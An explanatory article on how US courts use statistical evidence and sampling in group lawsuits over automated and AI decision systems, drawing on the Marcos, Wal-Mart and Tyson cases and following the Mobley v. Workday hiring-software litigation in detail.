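# Can courts establish harm from a deployed AI system using statistical evidence?

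## How a group of people can sue over one automated system

Employers, lenders, insurers and government agencies use automated systems, many of them built on artificial intelligence (AI), to make or guide decisions about large numbers of people. People harmed by such a system can ask a court for money or for an order to change the system, and they often try to sue as a group because the same system dealt with all of them. Their evidence is largely statistical. Suppose that a lender's system rejects 100,000 applicants, and a comparison with similar applicants shows that a lawful process would have rejected about 95,000. About 5,000 of the rejections were wrongful, but nobody can tell which ones, because the comparison gives only overall rates and the lender's records don't distinguish wrongful rejections from the rest. Judges, mostly in the United States, have had to decide what people can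 prove with such figures.

Lawyers can use statistics to show that a system caused harm, how much harm it caused, or whom it harmed. Figures that work well for one purpose may be useless for another. In the lender's case, the surplus of 5,000 rejections is strong evidence that the system did harm. It also gives a fair idea of the amount, which is about $10 million if each wrongful rejection cost the applicant $2,000. But it does not show who should be paid. An equal split would give each of the 100,000 people $100, which is $1,900 too little for 5,000 of them and $100 too much for everyone else. *Personalized Class Actions*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, says a method has "defendant-accuracy" if the defendant pays a total equal to the total harm, and "plaintiff-accuracy" if each person who sues receives what that person's own injury merits. According to the article, statistical methods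 achieve defendant-accuracy but not plaintiff-accuracy.

### How much proof a civil court requires

The usual standard of proof in American civil cases is the "preponderance of the evidence", which means a party has to show that its version is more likely than not, according to the trade publication HR Dive. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay, the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that this standard is the default and that it applies to job discrimination suits. A stricter standard applies where a statute or the Constitution requires one, and in rare cases where the government takes unusually coercive action, such as revoking a person's citizenship.

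The employees in that case wanted the employer to meet a higher standard of proof, partly because employers control much of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that employers also control much of the evidence in discrimination suits, where the ordinary standard applies. A company that uses an automated system, or its supplier, will usually hold the logs, inputs and settings, but by the Court's reasoning this imbalance does not by itself change how much proof either side must provide.

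A rejected applicant who sues alone, with only the comparison of rates as evidence, can show a 5% chance (5,000 in 100,000) that the lender wronged her. The "more likely than not" standard requires more than 50%. All 100,000 applicants together can show that the lender very probably wronged thousands of them, but not which ones. Whether they get anything for it depends a good deal on the form in which they sue.

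### Class actions, collective actions and mass torts

*Class Action Lawsuits* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) defines a class action as a lawsuit in which a named plaintiff sues for herself and for others in a similar position, the class members, so that the court can settle the questions they share. The members don't have to do anything, but the result binds them, win or lose, unless they opt out. The rules allow members to opt out of most class actions for money, but not of every kind of class action.

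A collective action, by contrast, covers only the people who sign up. Workers can bring one under some US employment laws, including those on overtime and age discrimination. The size of the group depends on how many people hear about the case and decide to join, and a rejected job applicant may never have known that software played a part in the decision.

A mass tort is a large set of injury suits over the same product or conduct, in which each plaintiff sues only for herself. If the suits are in federal courts across the country, a panel of judges can send them to one judge for the stages before trial. This is called multidistrict litigation. That judge supervises the exchange of documents, decides once for all the cases which expert testimony is admissible, and may hold a few test trials to estimate what the claims are worth. Each plaintiff still has to prove that the product or conduct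 caused her own injury. *Amendments to Federal Rules Effective December 1, 2025* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, lists a new federal rule for multidistrict litigation, Rule 16.1.

### What a judge checks before a class can go ahead

A lawsuit can proceed as a class action only if a judge allows it to go forward for the whole group, a decision called certification. An applicant who lost $2,000 will not pay an expert $200,000 to analyze a lender's model, and neither will any of the others on their own, so most of the claims will not be pursued if the judge refuses certification. Once a class is certified, the lender faces all of the claims at once and has a strong reason to settle.

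One of the things the judge checks is commonality, which means that the members share a question whose answer helps to resolve every claim. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women employed by the retailer tried to sue together over pay and promotion. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the answer to the shared question must settle an issue central to each claim "in one stroke", and it did not find a common reason behind the millions of separate employment decisions the women were challenging. If applicants instead challenge a single scoring model, one test of that model could show whether it marks down applicants over forty because of their age, and the result would apply to every older applicant's claim.

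Most class actions for money must also meet a harder requirement, predominance. The federal rule requires shared questions to "predominate over any questions affecting only individual members". The Federalist Society's summary of a later Supreme Court case, *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, explains a common question as one that the parties can argue with general proof for the whole class. Salib (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions*, gives asbestos as an example of the opposite, because a court would have to decide separately for each member whether a company's asbestos caused that person's cancer. The lender's class has the same weakness. The same model assessed every applicant, but a court would still have to decide whether a lawful model would have approved each one.

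A third requirement, standing, applies to anyone who sues in a US federal court, alone or in a group. The person must have suffered a concrete injury. An applicant whom a faulty model scored too low, but who still got the loan on the same terms, may not have standing.

### Samples, margins of error and significance

With 100,000 files, an expert will often be able to study only some of them, so it matters how the expert chooses them. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of a manual written for American judges, describes random sampling, in which the investigator lists the whole population and then picks items from it by chance, so that every item has a known, nonzero probability of being picked. A folder of complaints and a set of cases that attorneys have picked for trial are not random samples, so both are open to selection bias, the error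 that arises when the cases examined differ systematically from the rest.

Making a sample bigger does not make it representative. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* magazine used replies from 2.4 million people to predict that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 57% to 43%. Roosevelt won by 62% to 38%. The magazine had taken names from telephone books, club rosters and similar lists, which over-represented richer people. Only about a quarter of the people it wrote to had answered.

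A random sample can still be off by luck, and the margin of error measures by how much. For a proportion, such as the share of rejections that were wrongful, the usual formula at 95% confidence is

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where *p* is the proportion and *n* is the number of cases in the sample. To plan a study the investigator turns the formula round and solves for *n*. Nobody knows *p* yet, so the cautious choice is 0.5, the value that gives the widest margin. For a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or 384.16, and 385 random cases will do. Narrowing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,067, a figure that Kaye and Stern work out for a study of road accidents. The size of the population hardly comes into it: 385 cases serve about as well for ten million decisions as for 100,000.

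Suppose that, unlike in the opening example, a reviewer can tell a wrongful rejection from a proper one by reading the file. She reads 385 files chosen at random from 100,000 rejections and finds that about 5% were wrongful. The margin of error at that rate is about 2.2 percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly 2,800 to 7,200 wrongful rejections. This is ample proof that the system did harm, but it is a rather imprecise basis for calculating damages, and it doesn't show which of the other 99,615 people were wrongly rejected.

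A sample can be used to estimate an amount of money in much the same way. Richard Nixon sued for the value of his presidential papers, which filled 20,000 boxes, and his side's appraisers valued a random sample of 500 boxes. In the simplified version that Kaye and Stern use for teaching, the boxes averaged $2,000, which put the total at $40 million, with a 95% range of $36 million to $44 million. They regard the sampling as sound and see little need for a larger sample, but note that the other side could still attack the appraisals. A margin of error accounts only for chance in which items are sampled, so no formula will reveal whether the reviewer of the loan files has a wrong idea of what counts as wrongful.

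The "95%" means that if investigators drew many samples and computed a range from each, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true figure. Judges have sometimes written, incorrectly, as if 95% were the probability that the true figure lies inside the one range before the court.

Statistical significance addresses a different worry, that a disparity might be due to chance. For the conspiracy trial of the paediatrician Benjamin Spock, the court clerk selected a panel of 350 potential jurors, of whom only 102 were women. A fair draw from a population that was half female would have produced about 175. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, and here it is practically zero. With 155 women, it would have been about 4%. Analysts commonly call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%, and the Supreme Court said in 1977 that, in large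 samples, a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a suspect explanation. Kaye and Stern point out that the 5% line is only a convention. A p-value of 4% also does not mean that there is a 96% chance of discrimination, so it cannot be compared directly with the "more likely than not" standard.

Automated systems can make so many decisions that a difference between groups is statistically significant without being big enough to matter to a court. Suppose a system rejects 50% of one group of 100,000 applicants and 50.5% of another group of the same size. The p-value is between 2% and 3%, so the half-point gap is significant and probably real. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the same gap could easily be due to chance.

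### Why AI makes claims both more alike and less alike

The points so far apply to any computer program, or even a rulebook. The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend argued in 2026 that AI in particular has two opposing effects on group lawsuits. Coleman (2026) reviews his article in *Private Enforcement in the Artificial Intelligence Age* and calls his case for group litigation convincing but cautious.

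When a single system replaces many human decision-makers, everyone's complaint has the same source, which Wilf-Townsend calls the homogenizing effect. The women in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* faced many managers who each used their own judgment. If one algorithm had made those decisions, an expert could have tested it for bias, and the result would have mattered to every woman it had assessed. This argument is persuasive for commonality but weaker for predominance, because a shared cause does not show who would have done better under a lawful system, and a company can often argue that its staff were free to overrule the software.

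AI that tailors its output has the opposite, differentiating effect. Wilf-Townsend imagines a brokerage that sells investments through a chatbot. No two customers have the same conversation, and such systems usually have some built-in randomness, so even two customers with the same finances and wishes may get different advice. If customers sue for deception, the court may have to read what the chatbot told each of them. But he notes that human brokers never gave identical advice either, so the chatbot makes a class action harder only where it replaces something uniform, such as a standard web page, and where the differences matter to the legal claim.

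Whether people can sue as a group depends partly on how legislators write the law. A claim can be based on what a company did "upstream", such as training a model, or on what the model later produced for a particular person. Coleman notes that upstream claims suit group litigation better because a court can assess one model for everybody. Legislators can also ban the use of a certain kind of tool outright, in which case the court only has to determine whether the company used the tool on each class member.

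## When a court will accept a sample in place of every claim

A court that lets a large group sue may still have thousands of individual claims to resolve. Hearing them all could take years, so lawyers have proposed trying a random sample and applying the results to the rest. American judges developed most of the law on this in cases unrelated to software, and people who sue over an AI system will have to argue from those rulings.

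### How 137 claims stood in for 9,541

After Ferdinand Marcos, the ruler of the Philippines, fled to Hawaii in 1986, victims of his regime brought a class action against him. The class covered civilians whom military or paramilitary forces had tortured, executed or made to "disappear" since 1972, and the families of the dead. In 1992 a jury held his estate liable. Judge Fletcher's opinion in *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos* (1996) describes how the trial court then calculated compensation. The court received 10,059 claim forms, rejected 518 that were invalid on their face, and had a computer pick 137 of the other 9,541 at random.

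Sol Schreiber, a court-appointed expert, supervised sworn interviews in the Philippines with the 137 claimants and their witnesses. The estate's lawyers could have questioned them but did not attend. Schreiber recommended rejecting six of the claims, or 4.4%, mostly for lack of proof that soldiers or paramilitaries had committed the abuse, and he rounded this rate up to 5% for the claims outside the sample. He then valued each of the 131 valid claims and applied the average for each kind of abuse to the claimants outside the sample.

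| | Torture | Summary execution | Disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims left after the first screening | 5,193 | 3,404 | 944 |
| Presumed valid after the 5% discount | 4,933 | 3,234 | 897 |
| Average award in the sample | $51,719 | $128,515 | $107,853 |
| Recommended total | $255.1 million | $415.6 million | $96.7 million |

The recommendations came to about $767 million. The jury rejected only two of the 137 claims and departed from Schreiber's figures in 46 instances, but it adopted his awards for the people outside the sample. The estate therefore got a 5% discount on those claims, although the jury's rejections in the sample implied about 1.5%. Nobody tried to identify which of the remaining claims were invalid. By the plaintiffs' account, all 9,404 unsampled claimants would share the money. For torture, an equal split would be about $49,000 each, regardless of how long the person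 had been held.

The plaintiffs' statistician, James Dannemiller, accepted that a 5-point margin of error would ordinarily require 384 claims, but he used about 137 because he expected most of the claims to be valid. This is sound for estimating how many claims are valid, since the usual formula gives about 138 if 90% of them are. But a sample that size may be too small to estimate what the claims are worth. The average for disappearances came from 17 valid claims and set the value of 880 others. The estate objected to the averages too late for the appeals court to consider the point. Thirteen of the 137 claimants were replacements for people the lawyers had failed to reach, which could bias the sample if the missing people had weaker or stronger claims.

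The appeals court upheld the method by two votes to one. The estate had argued that sampling violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Fletcher answered that the estate's interest was "only in the total amount of damages for which it will be liable". Sampling carried a somewhat greater risk of error than separate hearings, but holding nearly 10,000 hearings was not feasible. She added in a footnote that class members might have a better objection than the estate, since some would receive less than a hearing would have given them, but none had raised it.

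Judge Rymer dissented. She accepted that Marcos had harmed a great many people, "but the question is which people, and how much", and she thought the estate had a right to contest each claim individually. In her view, if there were too many claims for a real trial, the court should not have certified the class. She felt the same "profound disquiet" that another appeals court had expressed in 1990, when it blocked a plan to let 41 asbestos cases set the damages for about 3,000 people. The lawyers were to choose 30 of those 41 cases, so the plan had a selection bias problem that the Marcos sample largely avoided.

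Fletcher's reasoning is persuasive when a defendant has already lost on liability and only the total it must pay is undecided, but much less so when the law gives the defendant a separate defense against each claimant.

### Why the women at Wal-Mart could not use a sample

Employers accused of discrimination have such a defense. The suit against Wal-Mart covered about 1.5 million women who worked or had worked at some 3,400 stores and who complained that local managers favored men in pay and promotion. In 2010 the appeals court that had approved the Marcos plan proposed to use it again. A court-appointed official would take evidence from a sample of the women and estimate the share with valid claims and the average pay they had lost. The court would then apply both figures to the whole class.

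In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes*, Justice Scalia (2011) rejected a plan to calculate back pay for the whole class from a sample of claims, calling it "Trial by Formula." Under Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, an employer that can show a lawful reason for turning down a particular woman owes her no back pay. If the sample showed lawful reasons in 30% of cases, Wal-Mart's total back pay would fall by 30%, but it could not use its defense against any individual woman outside the sample. The Rules Enabling Act forbids courts to use procedural rules, including the class action rule, to change substantive rights, so the formula could not replace individual hearings. All nine justices joined this part of the opinion.

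The Supreme Court justices split five to four on whether the women suing Wal-Mart had enough in common to sue as a class. Statistician Richard Drogin used regression analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. He found gaps in promotion between men and women that he thought only discrimination could explain. Labor economist Marc Bendick found that Wal-Mart promoted a smaller share of women than its competitors did. About 120 women gave sworn accounts of discrimination. A sociologist testified that Wal-Mart's culture left it "vulnerable" to bias, but he could not say whether stereotypes affected 0.5% or 95% of its decisions.

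The majority thought this evidence too weak to prove a company-wide policy. A gap across a region of about 80 stores might come from only a few of them. There was one sworn account for every 12,500 women, and the accounts concerned only 235 stores. By comparison, the government had produced about 40 accounts for a class of about 334 people in a 1977 case. The larger problem was that Wal-Mart left pay and promotion to its managers' discretion. Proof that one manager had abused that discretion would not show that another had, even if the figures showed a gap in every store.

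Justice Ginsburg replied that Drogin's analysis did show disparities within stores and that he had accounted for job performance and length of service. She also regarded giving managers so much freedom as itself a company-wide policy, which a court could test for everyone at once. Salib thinks she was right about this and that the majority confused having a common question with being able to win on it.

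Scalia repeated an earlier statement by the Court that everyone who took a biased test could sue as a class, and he noted that Wal-Mart had no test or other company-wide method of evaluation. A scoring model is much like a test, so the statement helps applicants who sue an employer over its model. But under the ruling on Trial by Formula, the employer could still contest each applicant's back pay. For example, it could show that an applicant lacked a license the job required, whatever a sample showed about other people.

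### When an average can prove one person's claim

Five years later, the Supreme Court accepted a sample in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo*. Workers at a Tyson pork plant in Iowa wanted overtime pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had never recorded that time. Justice Kennedy's opinion describes how the workers' expert, Kenneth Mericle, analyzed 744 videotaped observations and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day in the cut and retrim departments and 21.25 minutes in the kill department. A second expert, Liesl Fox, added the relevant average to each worker's recorded hours and subtracted any dressing time Tyson had already paid for. A worker whose total passed 40 hours a week was due overtime.

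Kennedy gives the example of a worker in the kill department who had 39.125 recorded hours in a six-day week and had been paid for one hour of dressing:

39.125 + 2.125 − 1 = 40.25 hours

Tyson owed this worker a quarter of an hour of overtime a week. If the true average were 15 minutes, dressing would take 1.5 hours a week. The worker's total would then be 39.625 hours, and the worker would have no claim. Fox concluded that 212 of the 3,344 workers had no claim, and her figures supported about $6.7 million for the others. The jury decided that dressing during meal breaks did not count as work and awarded about $2.9 million.

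Tyson Foods complained in its *Reply Brief of Petitioner* that the study treated every worker as identical to a hypothetical average. Kennedy refused to ban such evidence. He held that plaintiffs can justify a sample by showing that each class member could have relied on it in an individual suit. The Tyson workers met this test because they worked in one plant, did similar jobs and came under the same pay policy. By contrast, a woman suing Wal-Mart on her own could not have won by describing how other managers had treated other women.

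A single worker could have used the study because the time records were missing. Employers have a legal duty to record working time. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), the Court held that when an employer breaks this duty, workers may prove their hours by "just and reasonable inference". Without this rule, an employer could defeat claims by keeping no records. If Tyson had recorded everyone's time, the workers would not have needed Mericle's averages.

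Justice Thomas dissented in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Mericle's data showed that one worker needed about 35 seconds to put on gear at the locker and another more than ten minutes. Donald Brown, an employee, testified that it took him around two minutes, while the average for his department was 6.4, so Thomas doubted that Brown could have won an individual suit with the study. He also read the 1946 case as allowing estimates of how much an employer owed only where the employer had certainly broken the law. At Tyson, the average also determined whether some workers were owed anything, and another 282 of them would have no claim if it was even slightly too high.

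This criticism is serious, and the verdict made the problem worse. The jury awarded a single sum without stating an average time, so nobody knows which workers it believed had worked more than 40 hours a week. Chief Justice Roberts, who agreed with Kennedy about the study, doubted that the trial court could divide the money properly. Kennedy left the problem to that court and noted that Tyson had opposed a two-stage trial designed to avoid it.

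### If the deployer kept no decision logs

Suppose a lender kept its application forms and final decisions but not the scores its model produced. The applicants' expert obtains the model and runs it on 400 randomly chosen forms from people over forty, changing only the age. The model takes between 11 and 13 points off nearly every score. An older applicant suing alone could use this study to show that the model had cut her own score by about 12 points, so under Kennedy's test a class could use it too. The lender could argue that the expert had tested the wrong version of the model, but that argument would be the same for every applicant.

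Suppose instead that the expert reviews 400 rejections and finds that 5% were wrongful. A rejected applicant outside the sample would then have only a 5% chance of having been wronged, so she could not win with the study alone. Under Kennedy's test, neither could a class. An average is good evidence about one person only if the group's members are alike in what it measures. The older applicants were alike because they all lost about 12 points, but the rejected applicants were not, because a few were wronged and most weren't.

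The missing scores would probably help these applicants less than the missing time records helped Tyson's workers, unless a law had required the lender to keep the scores. Kennedy relied on a breach of a statutory duty, and a lender with no duty to keep logs could say it had done nothing wrong. Thomas warned that the ruling would force employers either to record anything that might matter in a lawsuit or to have averages used against them. That complaint is fair from a company that would have to time people getting dressed, but weaker from one whose software could save each score automatically.

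A sample also has to measure the wrong the court is considering. In *Comcast Corp. v. Behrend* (2013), a dispute over monopoly prices, the Supreme Court rejected a damages model because, as Salib explains, it assumed four kinds of unlawful conduct and only one was still in the case. If a court allowed only the age claim against the lender, an estimate of losses from every fault in the lender's model would fail for the same reason.

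### The argument over statistical justice

Legal scholars disagree about how far the Tyson decision reaches. In a 2017 passage that Salib quotes, Robert Bone argued that its principles "justify sampling in a wider range of cases". Alexandra Lahav had already defended the practice in *The Case for "Trial by Formula"* (2012), largely on grounds of equal treatment. Separate juries can award very different sums to people with much the same injury, and a formula would treat them alike. But an average also gives the same sum to people with very different injuries, as the Marcos case shows. A court can reduce this problem by splitting the class into smaller groups, as the trial court there did with torture, execution and disappearance, but each group then needs a big enough sample of its own.

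Both defendants and class members can object on due-process grounds. A defendant loses the chance to question people whose claims might have failed. Tyson cross-examined only four class members, and Thomas thought it might have owed far less if it had been able to question more. A class member with a strong claim loses the difference between the average award and what a jury would have given her. That may be acceptable for someone with a $2,000 loss, who would probably get nothing without a class, but it is much harder to justify for someone with a serious injury who could afford to sue alone.

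Salib would use the sample to predict a separate result for each claimant instead of awarding an average. A jury would decide a random sample of claims, and its decisions would train a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in known examples and applies them to new ones. The model would then use the evidence on each remaining claimant to predict what the jury would have decided. In the Marcos case, a person whose file described a year in detention could have received more than someone held overnight. Salib reads the Supreme Court's decisions as requiring reasonably accurate results for each class member, and he expects a good model to be at least as accurate as the statistical methods the Court already accepts. He points out that judges invented those methods, so existing law will rarely settle whether a new one is acceptable.

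It is less clear that the model would have enough to learn from. Courts have approved plans with anywhere from 13 to 2,000 sample cases, according to Salib, and 137 decisions would be few for a model that had to weigh a dozen features of every file. The model would also need informative evidence about every claimant. At Tyson it could have used a worker's job and equipment, but no record showed how fast most of the workers dressed. An applicant whose lender never saved her score would have a similar problem. A model that imitates a jury will also repeat the jury's mistakes. Salib answers that the ordinary safeguards of a trial would keep bias out of the sample decisions, and that a jury's reasons are no easier to inspect than an algorithm's.

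He also describes a weaker version, in which the prediction would stand unless one side challenged it. This is easier to reconcile with the Wal-Mart ruling, because an employer could still raise its defense against any individual. But a company facing thousands of claims would have a strong incentive to challenge many of the predictions, and the court would then have to hear those claims one at a time.

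## Hiring software: Mobley v. Workday

Justice Scalia's remark that everyone who took a biased test could sue as a class is important in a lawsuit over hiring software. Workday, a California company, sells a platform that employers use to collect and process job applications, with optional AI features that assess applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and every employer turned him down. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

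### How a software company became the defendant

The federal laws against job discrimination cover employers, their agents and employment agencies, so Mobley had to fit Workday into one of these groups. He failed at first, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed his complaint in January 2024, partly because it did not tie a specific practice to a disparity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley filed a new version with more detail about his applications. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable.

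In July 2024 Lin let part of the case go ahead. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that Workday was its customers' agent, because they had allegedly given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and kept those based on disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms a legally protected group more than others, whatever the intent.

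Lin limited this theory. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and then refuses to interview the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because the employer alone chose the criterion. Workday could be liable because Mobley alleges that its software takes part in the choice.

At that stage Mobley's main evidence was his own run of rejections. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports, for example, that Mobley applied for a customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Lin reasoned that the number and timing of the rejections, together with Mobley's claim that Workday had trained its AI on biased data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications.

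This was enough for the suit to proceed, but it is weak evidence of discrimination. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, drawn from a Workday witness, of more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting product and more than 27 million job offers. That is about 7.6 offers for every 100 applications. If each of 100 applications independently had that chance, an applicant would get no offers about once in 2,700 times. If each had a 1% chance, it would happen 37% of the time. So a hundred rejections may be remarkable or quite ordinary, depending on the jobs and the applicant. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation, but it could come from an employer's own rule, such as a required license, in which case Workday would be in the same position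 as the spreadsheet maker.

### Why the judge found a "unified policy"

In February 2025, Mobley and four other applicants over forty asked the court to turn the age claim into a collective action. Judges in California's federal courts usually decide such requests in two steps. At the first, the judge looks mainly at the allegations, a standard that Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called a "low bar". Approval only means that possible members receive notice and can sign up. At the second, after the two sides have exchanged evidence, the defendant can ask for decertification, and the judge examines the evidence more strictly.

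Lin granted the request on May 16, 2025, in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". She counted an applicant as denied if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

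Workday objected that it had no uniform policy, because employers choose whether to use its AI features. Lin answered that her definition already excludes anyone whose employer kept the features off, and that the others shared a policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system on their applications. The questions of how the system works and whether it has a disparate impact on people over forty would have the same answers for all of them. She quoted the remark about biased tests from *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* in support.

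The company also argued that any effect would vary between employers. Mobley himself alleges that one tool, the Workday Assessment Connector, can detect an employer's dislike of a protected group and recommend fewer people from that group. (Workday says the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI.) Lin replied that in nearly every large disparate-impact case the effect is stronger in some parts of an organization than in others, and that plaintiffs can rely on the net effect of a single policy. She cited a case about promotions at the retailer Costco, in which the company's expert wanted to analyze each region separately. The court preferred a nationwide analysis because top management set Costco's promotion practices.

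Lin's reasoning is strong for a feature that applies one model to every application. It is weaker for a tool that learns from each employer's staff, because that tool may be a different test at every company and, unlike Costco's regions, Workday's customers do not share a head office. Lin left this question for the second step, when Workday could offer evidence that its system does not work in a unified way.

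Workday also argued that the applicants differed too much in their qualifications and success. Lin answered that the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which even someone who would not have got the job can suffer. An applicant who plans to apply again therefore has standing to seek an order changing the software. An applicant's qualifications could affect whether she can claim damages, but Lin suggested that the court could decide damages individually after a group trial.

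### Two tests for a disparity

To establish their claim, the applicants must show a significant disparate impact, identify the practice at issue and show that it caused the disparity. Experts commonly use two tests for disparity. One is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, dividing the lower group's selection rate by the higher group's gives a selection ratio, and a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of a disparity. For example, if 100 of 1,000 older applicants and 140 of 1,000 younger ones advance to an interview, the rates are 10% and 14%, and the ratio is 0.71. The agencies wrote the rule for race, sex and ethnic groups, so it serves only as a benchmark in an age case.

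The standard-deviation test asks whether the gap could be due to chance. It divides the gap by the standard error, which is roughly the difference that luck alone would typically produce between the two groups:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here *p* is the share of all applicants who advance, 240 of 2,000 or 12%, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the groups. The standard error is about 1.45 percentage points, so the gap of 4 points is about 2.75 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 0.6% of the time. If only 10 of 100 older and 14 of 100 younger applicants advance, the ratio is still 0.71, but the gap is about 0.87 standard errors, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 38% of the time.

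A small employer can therefore fail the four-fifths rule by bad luck. At Workday's volumes, by contrast, a gap can pass the rule and still be statistically significant. The half-point gap between two groups of 100,000 described earlier is significant, yet the selection ratio is 0.99. The ratio also depends on which outcome the expert counts. In the first example, employers reject 90% of the older applicants and 86% of the younger ones, so the two groups look much alike if the expert compares rejection rates.

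### How pooled rates mislead

Both tests can give badly wrong results if an expert combines data from different jobs. In this example, 5% of applicants advance for job A and 20% for job B, with no difference by age within either job.

| | Older applicants | Older who advance | Younger applicants | Younger who advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Job B | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
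| Both jobs pooled | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 1,000 | 170 (17%) |

The pooled selection ratio is 0.47 and the gap is about six standard errors, but only because most of the older applicants applied for the job that was harder to get. An expert who saw only the bottom row would wrongly report severe discrimination.

Pooling can also hide a real disparity. Suppose 5% of 200 older applicants and 10% of 800 younger ones advance for job C, while 20% of 800 older applicants and 40% of 200 younger ones advance for job D. In both jobs, older applicants advance at half the rate of younger ones. Yet the pooled rates are 17% for the older group and 16% for the younger, because most of the older applicants applied for job D, which is easier to advance in.

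An expert can avoid both mistakes by calculating, for each job, how many older applicants would have advanced if age had made no difference, and then adding up the shortfalls. For job C, 90 applicants advanced. Older people made up a fifth of the applicants, so about 18 of those 90 should have been older, but only 10 were. For job D, 240 applicants advanced, of whom about 192 should have been older, but only 160 were. The total shortfall is 40 people, or about six standard errors. The same calculation for jobs A and B gives no shortfall.

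This method fits Lin's reasoning about net effects, because it can combine hundreds of employers into one figure even if the software does more harm at some than at others. But it requires data on each applicant's age, the job they applied for and the outcome. Workday's customers span many industries, so a court could learn very little from a single rate pooled across all of them. Even within one job, an expert would want to compare people with similar qualifications, since Workday is likely to argue that any remaining gap reflects skills and experience.

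### What the applicants could find out

In July 2025 Lin ruled that the collective she had approved also included people assessed by Spotlight and Fetch, two features that Workday had added by buying HiredScore in 2024. According to People Matters, Workday called HiredScore a "separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform". Lin again left the company's objections for the decertification stage.

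The Northern District of California's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025) then set out how people could join the case. Applicants would list the employers they had applied to through Workday, and an outside administrator would compare their answers with a list of employers that had used the AI features. Anyone with a match could join. The lawyers would ask the employers only later whether the software had recommended each person, and the plaintiffs would have to prove that it had not. An applicant could pass the administrator's check even if the software had never scored her, for instance if the employer turned the feature on after she applied.

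Evidence from employers came slowly. In January 2026, Lin wrote in the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". They had received Workday's customer list in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any customers. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reported that the lawyers disputed the criticism and were talking to the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of the group for older Americans, about joining the case.

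When the lawyers subpoenaed customers, some replied that Workday should supply the data. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on May 29, 2026 that she could not compel Workday to supply it. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes this result to Workday's contracts, under which each customer owns its own content. A year earlier, Lin had expected that Workday could retrieve the data under a contract exception for court orders, but Beeler held that the exception gave Workday no legal right to obtain the data on demand. The applicants had to collect the records from the employers, none of which is a defendant.

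In the same ruling, Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its own bias tests. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she accepted that attorney-client privilege covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday's public statements that it tests for bias did not waive the privilege. In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, Workday said it tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups", but the applicants cannot check this claim against the results.

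Beeler did order Workday to produce the demographic reports on its workforce that it files with the government, because Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring. According to CDF Labor Law, she noted that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value". But these reports cover only one of the more than 11,500 employers that use Workday's software, so they provide little evidence about the others.

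Applicants' ages are particularly hard to determine. Judge Lin pointed out in 2025 that graduation years or work history could stand in for age, as another judge had allowed in an age discrimination case against Google. The applicants in that case, *Heath v. Google LLC* (2018), later survived a motion to decertify their group, but they alleged intentional discrimination and so had to prove different things from the Mobley plaintiffs. Graduation years are a reasonable guide for most people, but they make people who studied late look younger, and some applicants leave them out. Workday says that some of the plaintiffs omitted signs of their age. People who hide their age may well differ from those who don't, so dropping them from the analysis could introduce selection bias.

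### The motions that the court will hear in March 2027

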